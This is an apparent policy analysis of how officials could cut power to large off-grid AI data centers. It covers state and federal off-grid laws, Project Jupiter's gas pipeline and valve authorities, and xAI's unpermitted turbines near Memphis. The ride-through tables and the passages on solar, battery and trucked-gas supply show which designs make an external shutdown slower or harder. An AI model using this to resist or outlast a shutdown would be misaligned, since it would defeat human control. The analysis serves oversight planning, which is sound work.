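Regulators can require a data center that wants grid power to accept limits on its use. The Utah Code's *Large-Scale Electric Service Requirements* (2025) covers requests for 100 MW or more. The customer needs a contract that the state's utility commission approves, and the contract must let the supplier cut back the customer's power if it uses more than the contract supports. The commission must also look into a flexible tariff, under which a utility could require a customer to reduce or stop its use.

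The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission, also influences data centers through their connection to the grid. Mondaq's *The Future Of Data Center Power* describes FERC's December 2025 order on data centers beside power plants. The order told the country's largest grid operator to offer them four kinds of transmission service, including an interim one for sites waiting for a full connection. The operator can interrupt this "non-firm" interim service when the grid is short of capacity.

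Most of these powers depend on either a grid connection or a sale of electricity. Regulators can attach conditions to a connection because the customer wants it, as Texas does with the shutoff equipment in Senate Bill 6. A company that sells electricity to another usually counts as a utility. In Reason's *Data Centers Use Lots of Electricity* (2026), Travis Fisher of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says such a sale makes a company answerable to many state and federal regulators. Utility regulators have neither basis for acting on a company that generates power only for its own computers and has no grid connection.

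Often one company owns the power plant and another owns the computers, as with the plant Williams is building for Meta in Ohio. Off-grid supply laws matter most for these arrangements because the laws let the plant's owner sell electricity without becoming a regulated utility.

### What the DATA Act would remove

Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Decentralized Access to Technology Alternatives Act of 2026* (2026), or DATA Act, on January 7, 2026. It would create a new kind of supplier, the "consumer-regulated electric utility", which could generate, store, transmit and sell electricity. To qualify, a supplier would have to meet four conditions:

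- It starts up after the bill becomes law.
- It serves only new loads that no retail supplier has served before.
- It has no connection to any other transmission or distribution system, even for backup.
- It operates independently of any public utility.

Several of the sites described earlier would fail these tests. Abilene has a grid connection, and the turbines at Vantage's data center in Virginia are already running. A future bridge plant could qualify at first, but it would lose its status as soon as it connected to the grid.

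A qualifying supplier would be exempt from the Federal Power Act, including its rules on rates, mergers and grid connections, and from the reliability standards that NERC enforces. The bill would also remove federal regulation of all "matters under the jurisdiction of" FERC or the Secretary of Energy. That appears to include the Secretary's emergency orders under section 202(c). Losing those orders would make little difference to cutting a data center's power, because they are a poor basis for shutting down a generator.

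The bill's list of rules that would no longer apply ends with those under "any other provision of Federal law", a phrase that could cause disputes. On its own, it would seem to cover pollution and nuclear safety rules too. But the list only gives examples of matters under FERC or the Secretary of Energy, so the more natural reading is that other federal agencies keep their powers.

When a supplier wants to put equipment in a public right-of-way, such as the land along a road, the bill would also let officials review only how the supplier will restore the land and plan for storms. A county therefore probably couldn't require an external cut-off before approving a power line along its road.

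The bill's strict rule on grid connections may matter more for cutting power than its exemptions do. Even a small backup connection would bring back all the federal regulation, so a developer who wants to avoid that has a reason to buy spare generators and batteries instead. The campus would then have no utility breaker and more equipment to keep it running when one source fails.

Neither chamber appears close to passing the bill. Nick Begich of Alaska introduced the House bill of the same title on April 21, 2026, and it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. The Senate bill went to the Energy and Natural Resources Committee. As of May, ModernAction's *DATA Act of 2026*, a page urging people to write to Congress about the bill, listed no scheduled vote. PolicyRisk's *DATA Act of 2026* still listed the bill as "Introduced" in June. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in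 early January 2027 will lapse.

Congress has made more progress on bills that would make grid-connected data centers cover their own costs. In July, a House committee voted 52 to 0 for a bill that would have state regulators consider charging large customers the full cost of the grid upgrades they need, according to POWER's *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge*. On November 19, the Senate passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act by 62 votes to 33, and WXXI News' *Senate passes bipartisan energy bill amid environmental concerns* (2026) reports that the bill now goes to the House.

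BAAJA would direct federal regulators to make large data centers cover their electricity and upgrade costs (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). Some of its provisions could also change companies' strategies for behind-the-meter generation (Vincent, 2026, *5 Things You Didn't Know About BAAJA and Data Centers*). To the extent that these bills keep data centers on the grid, utilities can still open a breaker to cut off their grid power.

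### Three state laws

The DATA Act wouldn't override state utility law, so a supplier could be free of federal regulation and still count as a utility under its state's law. In Utah, for example, a large utility has the sole right to serve large customers in its territory, with some exceptions. New Hampshire, Utah and West Virginia have each opened a route for private suppliers.

The New Hampshire General Court's *Off-Grid Electricity Provider* (2025) exempts a supplier from all of the state's public utility law if it begins operating after August 1, 2025 and has no grid connection, even for backup. To qualify, the supplier also can't cross a public road or right-of-way, which in practice puts the power plant and its customers on the same block of land. The law sets no minimum size.

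The statute gives no official the power to disconnect, inspect or suspend such a supplier. It leaves all other laws in force, including the state's siting law for energy facilities. It also requires the supplier to operate "independently of existing utilities and other regulated entities", and it is unclear whether a plant that buys its fuel from a regulated gas company would meet this requirement.

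Utah's law is much more detailed. Latitude Media's *Utah is taking a different approach to new data center load* describes three ways for large customers to get power. They can buy it from the utility, buy it from another supplier over the utility's lines, or use a "closed private generation system" with no connection to the local grid. A closed system must serve at least 100 MW of demand, and its owner is exempt from commission oversight "as a public utility".

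The commission still has some leverage over closed systems, because anyone who supplies power this way must register with it first. A supplier has to meet any reasonable technical and financial qualifications the commission sets and show that it has its environmental permits. If it falls short, it can't take on new customers and has 90 days to fix the problem. Under the Utah Code, a supplier whose registration the commission suspends or revokes must also eventually stop serving its existing customers. The exemption covers only suppliers that follow the chapter, including its registration requirement, which weakens any argument that the exemption overrides the commission's power.

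Suspension would be a very slow way to cut the power. The supplier can keep operating until its customer has had "a reasonable opportunity to secure alternative service arrangements", and the law sets no deadline for this. A customer that turned to the utility could wait up to six months for it to start work on the request, up to six more for the evaluation, and up to 60 days for the commission to rule on a contract. These steps could take about 14 months in total, not including the time to build a line.

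Governor Patrick Morrisey proposed West Virginia's microgrid law, and the House of Delegates passed it 88 to 22, according to The Intelligencer's *W.Va. House Passes Morrisey's Microgrid and Data Center Bill* (2025). The State of West Virginia's *West Virginia Certified Microgrid Development Program* explains that the Secretary of Commerce certifies the microgrid districts and the "high-impact" data centers they supply. A district has to benefit the state's economy and attract at least two businesses. These conditions screen projects before they start but don't address how to stop a microgrid once it is running.

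The table compares the DATA Act with the two state laws that spell out an exemption for suppliers with no grid connection.

| | DATA Act (not passed) | New Hampshire | Utah, closed systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum size | None | None | 100 MW |
| Power to disconnect | None | None | None |
| Power to inspect | None | None | None, but the supplier must submit documents |
| Power to suspend | None | None | Through the supplier's registration |
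| Effect of joining the grid | Federal exemption ends | State exemption ends | Needs the commission's approval |

### The case for and against

Supporters mostly cite speed and cost. Fisher says the studies a plant needs before it can connect to the grid take four to six years in some areas, and a plant with no connection doesn't need them. Kutak Rock's *Senator Tom Cotton Introduces Bill to Establish Consumer-Regulated Electric Utilities* lists another aim, freeing isolated systems from federal rules that weren't designed for them. That argument is reasonable for reliability standards, since a plant with no connection can't destabilize the grid.

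The Office of Senator Tom Cotton (2026) says that American leadership in AI should not raise energy bills in Arkansas. Fisher adds that private plants put the risk on their owners. If a utility builds plants and the AI boom ends, its other customers pay for them, whereas the owner of a private plant goes bankrupt.

The cost argument is strong for power lines and substations, because an off-grid campus doesn't use the public ones. It is weaker for equipment and fuel, because off-grid developers buy the same scarce turbines and gas as utilities. If that raises prices, everyone else pays more too.

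Mondaq's *The DATA Act Of 2026 And The Future Of Data Center Development* predicts controversy over the bill's exemption from reliability standards and questions whether every data center could do without a grid connection. The bill wouldn't speed up state and local permits, which can take a long time for a large power plant.

Opponents in New Hampshire worried about the effects on people living nearby. In The Dartmouth's *New energy law deregulates off-grid energy providers* (2025), Thomas Cormen, a Democratic state representative and computer scientist, objects to fan noise and warns that warm water from cooling systems could cause floods on frozen rivers. Junbo Zhao, an engineering professor, replies that environmental rules would still apply.

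Neither side seems to have considered emergency shutdown. Nobody quoted by Reason or The Dartmouth mentions it, and neither the U.S. Senate bill nor New Hampshire's statute provides for it. Utah's law requires plants that connect to the grid to give the state's utility commission their emergency response procedures and information on how the system is designed and operated. It has no such requirement for closed systems, perhaps because legislators saw an emergency mainly as a danger to the grid. If Utah officials needed to stop an off-grid plant, the commission might not have a plan of the plant on file.

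### Authorities that don't depend on the grid

Several other laws would still give officials authority over an off-grid plant. These laws concern pollution, safety or public order, so an official generally needs grounds of that kind to use them. An order would usually go to the plant's operator, because none of the off-grid laws described here requires an external cut-off.

- *Air and water permits.* A large gas plant needs an air permit, and a site that discharges cooling water may need a water permit. Regulators can take action against a plant that violates its permit or runs without one, and xAI's turbines around Memphis show how that works in practice. States can also hold back new permits. POWER reports that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered state agencies in July 2026 to do so for data centers of 50 MW or more until they complete an environmental study.
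- *Siting and land-use law.* New Hampshire's off-grid suppliers remain subject to the state's siting law, and the DATA Act would leave state and local siting rules in place. These rules matter mostly before construction.
- *Pipeline safety.* Regulators can restrict the use of a dangerous gas pipeline. This authority can stop a plant from outside the fence, because the pipeline has valves upstream of the site.
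- *Fire codes.* Fire officials can inspect buildings and act on hazards, including those from batteries and fuel tanks. During a fire they may need the power off for their own safety.
- *Nuclear licensing.* A commercial reactor needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission whether or not it supplies the grid. On the narrower reading of the DATA Act, that wouldn't change.
- *Courts.* A judge can order a company to stop running its generators and punish it for refusing. Somebody first has to bring a case and show a legal ground, such as a broken permit or a nuisance to neighbors.
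- *General emergency powers.* Governors and the president have emergency powers that aren't limited to utilities. Whether they could use them to shut down a private power plant because of what its computers were doing would depend on the wording of each statute and on the courts.

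## Project Jupiter, New Mexico: the gas supply of an off-grid campus

An off-grid campus has no utility breaker to open, but if it runs on gas, its fuel usually arrives through a pipeline that can be shut off at valves outside the site's fence. Project Jupiter, a Stargate campus near Santa Teresa in southern New Mexico, depends on a pipeline that hasn't been built yet. In October 2026 its data center buildings were nearly complete but had no power, according to KRWG's *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (2026).

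Oracle will own the campus's AI chips and OpenAI will use them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects computing power equivalent to 5.1 million H100s by the end of 2028, ten times its March 2026 estimate for Abilene. The site is designed for 2.45 GW, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026).

The developers first planned two gas plants. Their combined output would have been nearly 3,000 MW, according to a protest against the pipeline by the consumer group Public Citizen. In late April 2026 the developers switched to fuel cells from Bloom Energy. An Oracle executive estimated in October that the campus would need 7,000 of them, which works out to about 350 kilowatts each. Construction of the power plant hadn't started because the state hadn't issued an air permit.

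### Who held up the pipeline

The campus's fuel cells need natural gas, which Transwestern, a pipeline company owned by Energy Transfer of Dallas, wants to deliver through a line called the Green Chile Project. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) describes a pipe 17.77 miles long and 24 inches in diameter that could carry 400,000 dekatherms a day (a dekatherm is a million British thermal units). It would branch off an existing El Paso Natural Gas pipeline and serve only this campus.

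About 16 miles of the route cross federal land. The Bureau of Land Management (BLM) approved that part after a 14-day review under emergency procedures. Source NM's *BLM fast-tracks ‘Green Chile’ pipeline construction review for NM data center* (2026) reports that such a review would otherwise take a year.

Another 0.6 mile would cross land that New Mexico holds in trust to earn money for schools, hospitals and universities. Stephanie Garcia Richard, the state's Commissioner of Public Lands, refused to let the pipeline cross it. Her office barred construction there in a letter of March 20, and a spokesman said the company would have to find another route, according to Source NM's *NM state land commissioner rejects application for gas pipeline* (2026).

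Energy Transfer asked Land Commissioner Garcia Richard to reconsider, and she refused again on July 14. Her legal ground both times was that the project wasn't in the best interest of the trust. *New Mexico Land Commissioner Garcia Richard Again Denies Request* (New Mexico State Land Office, 2026) lists greenhouse gas emissions and the strain on water supplies among her reasons. *New Mexico land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter-related pipeline* (Bowling, 2026) reports that the company had 30 days to appeal and wouldn't say whether it planned to.

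A missing document caused at least as much delay. Transwestern had applied to FERC under a fast-track procedure that approves a project automatically if nobody protests. On April 13 FERC staff protested because the application lacked a finding from the state's historic preservation office that the line would affect no historic properties. Source NM's *Federal regulatory staff protest proposed New Mexico pipeline for data center* (2026) quotes a local organizer calling the protest "nearly unheard of". The preservation office did not receive the request for a review until April 14.

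Transwestern missed the May 13 deadline, so the pipeline now needs its own approval under section 7 of the Natural Gas Act. FERC's *Notice of Schedule for the Preparation of an Environmental Assessment* (2026) set September 4 for the assessment and December 3 for other agencies' decisions on federal permits. Under that schedule, the line could not open in August 2026 as originally planned. Energy Transfer now expects to open it in February 2027, according to Source NM's *Proposed gas pipeline for Project Jupiter data center delayed to 2027* (2026).

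The state's refusal may not last. A company with a section 7 certificate can use eminent domain, the power to take land for a public purpose in return for payment. In *PennEast Pipeline Co. v. New Jersey* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that this power extends to state-owned land. Energy Transfer has said that FERC will determine the final route.

### How things stood in early December 2026

FERC's staff found that the pipeline would have no significant environmental effects, according to WWNR's *McCuskey Leads 12-State Coalition Supporting New Mexico Pipeline Project*. Twelve other states urged FERC to approve it. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, objected on October 5 that the staff had ignored the campus's own emissions. *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review* (Bowling, 2026) quotes his argument that Jupiter "cannot function without the pipeline" and that the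 pipeline has no other purpose.

The air permit is also late. The state's Supreme Court paused the permit case on August 23, and Bowling (2026) reports in *New Mexico’s top court denies Project Jupiter request* that it refused to let part of the case resume. The court lifted the pause in September, and the hearing officer set a hearing for December 7. The developer then waived the November 23 deadline for a decision, according to Willis in *Project Jupiter developer waives air permit deadline*. Both the state and the developers asked to postpone the hearing. Gentin (2026) notes in *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* that the developers had not asked for a delay before.

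Meanwhile, Oracle is looking for other ways to power the site. It may truck in compressed gas at about four times the price of pipeline gas, according to Nexithon Technologies, which cites a Bloomberg report. Oracle has run a site near Salt Lake City on trucked gas for more than a year.

Oracle has also proposed connecting to the local utility, El Paso Electric, for late construction, equipment testing and emergency backup. The county had approved $165 billion in bonds for the project on the condition that it not affect other customers' electricity rates, so the commissioners would have to amend those terms. KRWG's *Oracle presents new Project Jupiter Community Benefits Agreement* (2026) reports that they were due to vote on December 8.

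If the commissioners agree, Jupiter will no longer be off-grid. Closing the gas line would then not guarantee a blackout, because the utility could still supply as much power as the connection can carry.

### Refusing a pipeline is easier than closing one

New Mexico kept power from reaching Jupiter without having to shut off an existing gas supply. Garcia Richard only had to decline a request to use land she manages, and delay worked in her favor. An official who wants to close a working pipeline has to act against a company that already has its permits and land rights, and a customer that depends on the gas. One critic of the air permit's timetable told Source NM (2026) that "once this thing is built, it's really impossible to undo it." That overstates the law, but undoing an approval is certainly harder than withholding it.

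In June 2021, a federal appeals court threw out FERC's approval of the Spire STL pipeline near St. Louis, which had been carrying gas since 2019. FERC then issued temporary approvals, and the gas kept flowing. The case for keeping the Green Chile pipeline open would be weaker, because households relied on Spire STL for heating and nobody outside the campus would rely on Green Chile.

Congress has passed BAAJA, an energy bill that would strengthen the position of projects that already have their permits. The Senate passed it in November, and the House then approved it by 249 votes to 176. *Washington Update* (2026), published by the law firm Mintz, reported on December 4 that the bill was on its way to President Trump, who had said he would sign it.

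Under the bill, agencies generally couldn't revoke or suspend permits for fully permitted projects with non-federal sponsors. If a court found an environmental review flawed, it could usually only send the approval back to the agency, and the approval would stay in force. Orders about dangerous pipes are issued under separate safety law, so these provisions may not affect them.

### Who operates the valves and who can order them closed

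Transwestern would own and operate the Green Chile line, including a metering station at each end. Pipeline companies run their lines from control rooms that may be hundreds of miles away. Federal rules adopted in 2022 require most new gas transmission lines of this size to have valves that close automatically or by remote control, or an equivalent technology. The operator must close these valves within 30 minutes of identifying a rupture. It could also use them to cut off a customer's gas supply.

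Two companies could therefore cut off the gas without help from anyone at Jupiter. Transwestern could close the line, and El Paso Natural Gas could stop supplying it from the other end. Source NM also describes plans for a second branch line, the Red Chile Lateral, 50 feet from the first. If it also served the campus, cutting off the gas would require closing both lines.

Several bodies could have a say in closing the valves, each on different grounds:

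- *The pipeline company* can stop the gas in an emergency or for repairs, and its contract and published terms of service may allow other reasons, such as unpaid bills. It can't abandon the service permanently without FERC's approval.
- *The federal pipeline safety agency*, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), can order a company to suspend use of a pipeline that is hazardous to life, property or the environment. It normally gives notice and a hearing first, but it can act without them when waiting would probably cause serious harm.
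- *A state commission* can usually give similar orders for pipelines that operate within one state. Green Chile would be part of an interstate system, so federal regulators would be responsible for its safety, and New Mexico's commission couldn't simply order it closed.
- *FERC* decides whether an interstate pipeline may provide a service and on what terms. It has no general power to close a line because it objects to what a customer does with the gas.
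- *Courts* can order a pipeline company to stop, as they can the owner of a generator, if somebody brings a case with a legal ground.

A dangerous AI system doesn't fit any of these grounds well. PHMSA's authority covers hazards from the pipeline, not from the computers its gas helps power. The fastest way to cut the gas might be to ask the pipeline company to close the valves and deal with any contract dispute later. If the company refused, officials would probably need a court order or broader emergency authority.

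### A working pipeline that a state closed

A regulator can act quickly when it has safety grounds, as it did with Pennsylvania's Mariner East 1 pipeline. The line carried natural gas liquids, such as propane, and belonged to Sunoco Pipeline, another Energy Transfer company. In early 2018, sinkholes opened near it in Chester County, where Sunoco was building new pipelines beside it.

On March 7, 2018, the chair of Pennsylvania's Public Utility Commission, Gladys Brown, signed an emergency order suspending the line's operation. She acted alone and without a prior hearing. The full commission confirmed the order on March 15 and let the line restart on May 3, after inspections, so the suspension lasted about eight weeks.

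The order was preventive, since the pipeline was in service and hadn't burst, but it still depended on a physical danger to the pipe. It went to Sunoco, whose staff carried it out, so no official had to operate a valve. Sunoco's customers had no part in the decision.

### How long a gigawatt could run after the valve closes

Closing the valve doesn't stop the computers immediately. How long they keep running depends on how much energy is left on the customer's side of the valve and how fast the campus uses it.

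Take a gas plant that supplies 1 GW and burns 9,000 Btu for each kilowatt-hour, a typical figure for smaller turbines and engines:

1,000,000 kilowatts × 9,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour = 9,000 million Btu per hour

A cubic foot of natural gas contains about 1,030 Btu, so the plant burns 8.7 million cubic feet an hour, or about 210 million a day.

Some gas remains in the pipe. The Green Chile line would have an internal volume of about 275,000 cubic feet. The gas inside is under pressure, so it would take up much more space at normal atmospheric pressure, which is 14.7 pounds per square inch (psi). A rough estimate of the usable amount is:

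usable gas = internal volume × usable pressure drop ÷ 14.7 psi

If we assume the pipe starts at 800 psi and the turbines need at least 300 psi, the usable drop of 500 psi gives about 9.4 million cubic feet of gas, enough for 65 minutes. The estimate treats methane as an ideal gas, which understates the amount in the pipe by perhaps a fifth.

The 65-minute figure applies if the operator closes the valve at the far end, which leaves all 17.8 miles of pipe connected to the plant. If the operator closes the valve at the campus end instead, the plant has only the gas in its own pipework, which would probably last a few minutes at most.

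Jupiter's fuel cells would use less gas. A supply of 400,000 dekatherms a day could support 2.45 GW only if they used no more than 6,800 Btu per kilowatt-hour, which is about what fuel cells of this kind need. At 9,000 Btu, the same pipeline could support only 1.85 GW. Fuel cells also accept gas at much lower pressure than large turbines do. If they can use the gas in the pipe down to 50 psi, it would last a little over two hours at 1 GW, or about 50 minutes at the full 2.45 GW.

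Batteries and diesel would add to that. The table shows how long each source could supply 1 GW alone.

| Source | Assumptions | Ride-through time at 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Gas in the plant's own pipework | valve closed at the campus end | a few minutes at most |
| Gas in the pipeline, for turbines | valve closed at the far end, 800 psi down to 300 | about 65 minutes |
| Gas in the pipeline, for fuel cells | valve closed at the far end, 800 psi down to 50 | about 2 hours |
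| Four-hour batteries | 4,000 megawatt-hours, fully charged | 4 hours |
| Diesel for one day | 1.7 million gallons, with generators for the full load | 24 hours |
| Diesel for two days | 3.4 million gallons, with generators for the full load | 48 hours |

The gas in the pipeline, and then the batteries, would run a 1 GW turbine campus for a total of about five hours. Diesel could extend that to days, but fuel cells designed for natural gas can't run on it, so a campus like Jupiter would need separate diesel generators. Those generators would burn about 70,000 gallons an hour, enough to empty a 9,000-gallon tank truck every eight minutes. Few developers are likely to store or deliver enough diesel to power the whole load.

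All these times get longer if the operator reduces the load and shorter if the load rises. A campus that shuts down three-quarters of its computers can run the rest about four times as long, so five hours becomes twenty. Running Jupiter at 2.45 GW for four hours would take 9,800 megawatt-hours of batteries.

Gas delivered by truck would bypass the pipeline valves, so closing them would be a less effective way to cut the campus's power. A large trailer of compressed gas carries perhaps 400,000 cubic feet, so 1 GW of fuel cells would need about 16 deliveries an hour. Trucking is practical for part of a campus but hard to imagine for all of Jupiter. Officials could stop the trucks at the road, and the site would then run on whatever gas it had stored.

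Restarting after the gas returns could be slow, because Bloom's fuel cells run at very high temperatures and typically need many hours to heat up from cold. Caterpillar's engines, by comparison, start in seconds.

### Campuses that run mostly on solar power

Closing pipeline valves is a much less effective way to cut power to a campus that rarely burns gas. Baranko, Campbell and colleagues (2024), in *Fast, Scalable, Clean, and Cheap Enough*, propose off-grid data centers powered by solar panels and batteries, with gas generators for the hours when those fall short. In one version, solar power supplies 90 percent of the electricity over a year. They estimate that electricity from this system would cost $109 per megawatt-hour, compared with $86 from off-grid gas turbines.

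The batteries in such a design have to last through the night and recharge from the panels the next day. A winter night in the American Southwest is about 14 hours long, so 1 GW of load would need around 14,000 megawatt-hours of storage, three and a half times as much as the four-hour batteries in the table provide.

If a pipeline company closed its valve during a sunny week, the computers at a solar campus might not lose any power. The shortage would come with the next long cloudy spell, and the operator could then slow the computers down until the weather improved. A reactor has a similar advantage because its fuel lasts for many months, but solar panels never need refueling. Cutting the power to a solar campus therefore means opening the on-site breakers between the panels, the batteries and the computers.

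## xAI in Memphis and Southaven: air permits as a way to stop turbines

If a gas plant runs without an air permit, its neighbors can sue, but a lawsuit may not stop the plant. Since 2024, xAI has run dozens of gas turbines without air permits at two sites around Memphis, Tennessee. The company, which Elon Musk founded and which makes the chatbot Grok, now belongs to SpaceX and calls itself SpaceXAI. Its opponents have won the main rulings in federal court, but by early December 2026 no court or regulator appeared to have forced it to turn off a turbine.

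### Memphis, 2024 to 2025

In June 2024 the Memphis chamber of commerce announced that xAI would build a supercomputer, Colossus 1, in the south of the city. The grid couldn't supply enough power at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025) reports that operations began that same month and that xAI had 35 turbines without permits. Together they could produce about 420 MW. xAI relied on an exemption that let it run them for 364 days, according to The Independent's *NAACP files intent to sue Elon Musk's xAI company over supercomputer air pollution*.

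In June 2025 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, gave notice that it intended to sue xAI. On July 2 the Shelby County Health Department gave xAI a permit for 15 permanent turbines of about 16 MW each. The department told the Tri-State Defender that xAI had met all federal, state and local requirements. It also said the turbines would have selective catalytic reduction, which removes most of the nitrogen oxides from the exhaust.

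The NAACP and a local group appealed, and the county's Air Pollution Control Board dismissed the appeal 6 to 1 on December 15. By then xAI had removed the other turbines. It told the TV station WREG that all the temporary units "have already been decommissioned" and that it was running only the turbines with a permit.

The turbines therefore ran for about a year before the county issued any permit. If the first ones started in June 2024, the 364 days ended at about the time the permit arrived. The complaints may have made the county and the company act faster, but nobody ordered the turbines shut off.

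### Southaven, 2025 to 2026

xAI did the same thing on a larger scale for its second Memphis data center, Colossus 2. The power plant is about a mile away in Southaven, across the state line, so Mississippi regulates turbines that power computers in Tennessee.

The NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) reconstructs the early months from public records. On July 25, 2025, xAI told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) that it planned to start with temporary turbines. Four days later, MDEQ replied in two paragraphs that the turbines needed no permit. It called them "mobile" because each would stay on a trailer, and "temporary" because each would be on site for less than 12 months. xAI began installing them within days.

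The number of turbines kept growing after the NAACP gave notice of a lawsuit in February 2026, as the table shows.

| Date | Temporary turbines at Southaven | Capacity | Basis for the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 18 | about 330 MW (estimate) | company reports to the state |
| December 2025 | 27 | at least 495 MW | company reports, and an aerial photograph in March |
| April 14, 2026 | 33 | about 600 MW (estimate) | aerial photograph |
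| Early to mid-July 2026 | 59 | about 1,100 MW (estimate) | press report |
| July 30, 2026 | 69 | about 1,300 MW (estimate) | company statement |
| August 31, 2026 | 58 running or available | about 1,100 MW (estimate) | company statement that 11 were off |

The 495 MW comes from an engineer's analysis for the NAACP. The estimates assume the other turbines average the same 18 MW, which may be low because some later turbines were larger. They fit Thomas's June survey, in which xAI had most of the 2 GW then running. The figure of 59 is from Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*.

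Meanwhile, xAI applied for a permit for a separate set of permanent turbines. MDEQ issued it in March 2026, between six and seven months later. The permit covers 41 turbines with a combined capacity of 1.2 GW, but none of the trailer-mounted units. The NAACP challenged this permit too, and the state's Permit Board upheld it after a hearing on November 9 and 10 (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*).

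### Whether a turbine on a trailer is "mobile"

Under the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, states write their own permit rules, which federal courts can also enforce once the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has approved them. Mississippi requires a permit before anyone starts to build a new stationary source of the main pollutants. A source that could emit more than 250 tons a year of any one of these pollutants needs a stricter permit, which requires the best available pollution controls and computer modeling of the effect on local air. The NAACP's engineer calculated that 33 turbines could emit about 2,500 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, ten times the threshold.

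Mississippi exempts mobile sources but doesn't define them. Federal rules define a mobile source as a motor vehicle, a nonroad vehicle or a nonroad engine. The turbines don't drive anywhere or carry anything, so they aren't either kind of vehicle. The definition of a nonroad engine excludes any engine that falls under EPA's emission standards for new stationary sources. Those standards cover all gas turbines except small ones, so a turbine of this size isn't a nonroad engine either, even on a trailer.

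The turbines also don't look very mobile. One common model at Southaven is almost 100 feet long and weighs more than 200,000 pounds. xAI has set its turbines on concrete pads and connected them to gas, water and power lines. The NAACP argues that the Clean Air Act has no exemption for temporary major sources. If it did, a company could keep replacing one set of turbines with another and never need a permit.

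EPA's rule of January 15, 2026, supports the NAACP on the central point by continuing to treat portable turbines as stationary sources, but the agency has also made things easier for companies like xAI. Simon (2026) reported in *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* that thermal drone images taken nearly two weeks after the rule showed xAI's turbines still running.

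The same rule set separate emission standards for temporary turbines. According to an EPA fact sheet (2026), a turbine that stays in place for more than 24 months loses its temporary status retroactively. EPA also wrote an exemption for portable turbines that count as nonroad engines, but Trinity Consultants' *EPA Finalizes NSPS KKKKa* notes that nobody can use it until EPA adopts emission standards for those turbines. If EPA does so, xAI's argument about mobile turbines could become much stronger for future plants.

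### What each side argues

xAI's best argument is that it asked the regulator and got a written answer. Governor Tate Reeves backed that answer in a letter to the court case, and MDEQ maintains that the turbines comply with state rules. A company that builds a plant after the responsible agency has told it no permit is needed is in a different position from one that hides what it is doing.

The company also points to its investment in Southaven, which it puts at $20 billion. In Memphis, it was spending $35 million on a substation and $80 million on a water recycling plant by mid-2025. It has promised pollution controls for its mobile turbines as well as the permanent ones.

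In June 2026 the Department of Justice joined the case on xAI's side. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing In Fight To Keep Gas Turbines Running*, the department argued that shutting off the turbines would harm national security because they power Grok, which the Pentagon uses. It also argued that permitting was up to Mississippi and that the state had decided the turbines didn't need permits.

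Residents mainly object to the pollution. Nitrogen oxides irritate the lungs and help form smog, and the American Lung Association gave the counties on both sides of the state line an F for ozone in 2026. The NAACP says that even with 27 turbines the plant could emit more than twice as much nitrogen oxide as the next largest industrial source in the Memphis area. (These figures describe what the turbines could emit at full output all year, not what anyone measured.)

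Two NAACP members who live within a mile of the plant told the court how it affects them. Stephanie Norvell, a cancer survivor, worries about gardening and having guests on her deck. Tracy Thornton now keeps his garage door closed. Other residents are suing over the noise.

MDEQ has been stricter about water. It learned at a meeting in July 2026 that xAI had started construction without stormwater permits, and it inspected the sites the next day. In August it sent two notices of violation with fines of up to $25,000 a day, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*. xAI told investors that the notices could cost it up to $6.1 million and that it was negotiating a settlement.

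### The lawsuit so far

Anyone must usually give 60 days' notice before suing to enforce the Clean Air Act, so that the company can comply or the government can act. The NAACP gave notice on February 13, 2026, and on April 14 sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech, which owns the plant's land. On May 6 the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would stop the unpermitted turbines while the case continued.

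Judge Debra Brown ruled on October 19 that the Department of Justice could join the NAACP's lawsuit against xAI but couldn't end it. The department had argued that the government has the final say over such suits. Brown replied that Congress wanted people to be able to sue even when federal and state governments decline to enforce the law, as Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) reports.

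On October 30, Judge Brown denied xAI's own request to dismiss the case. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* describes a 28-page opinion in which she rejects xAI's three main arguments: that the turbines are mobile, that the NAACP has no standing to sue, and that citizen suits under the Clean Air Act are unconstitutional. This is the latest substantive court ruling. Brown hasn't decided whether xAI is liable, and at the end of October she still hadn't ruled on the injunction the NAACP had requested almost six months earlier.

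The ruling didn't change what MDEQ does. The agency said that it wasn't a party to the case, that the order was "not binding upon the agency", and that it would review its policies once the litigation was over. That could take a long time, because the federal government asked for permission to appeal at the end of November (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*). An appeal at this stage wouldn't automatically pause the case, but a court could pause it.

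### How quickly air law can stop a plant

Air law offers five ways to stop a plant or put pressure on its owner. Their speed varies from hours to years.

| Tool | Who decides | Time from complaint to effect | Use against xAI's temporary turbines at Southaven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit requirement | state or county regulator | none, if the regulator enforces it before construction | MDEQ exempted the turbines |
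| Administrative order | state regulator or EPA | 6.5 months from the NAACP's notice to the first shutdowns, about 17 months to the last | xAI agreed to a removal schedule |
| Daily fines | usually a court | after a judgment, which can take years | none so far |
| Injunction | court | 60 days' notice, then at least another 6 months here | undecided at the end of October |
| Section 303 emergency power | EPA, or a court at its request | hours or days | apparently not used |

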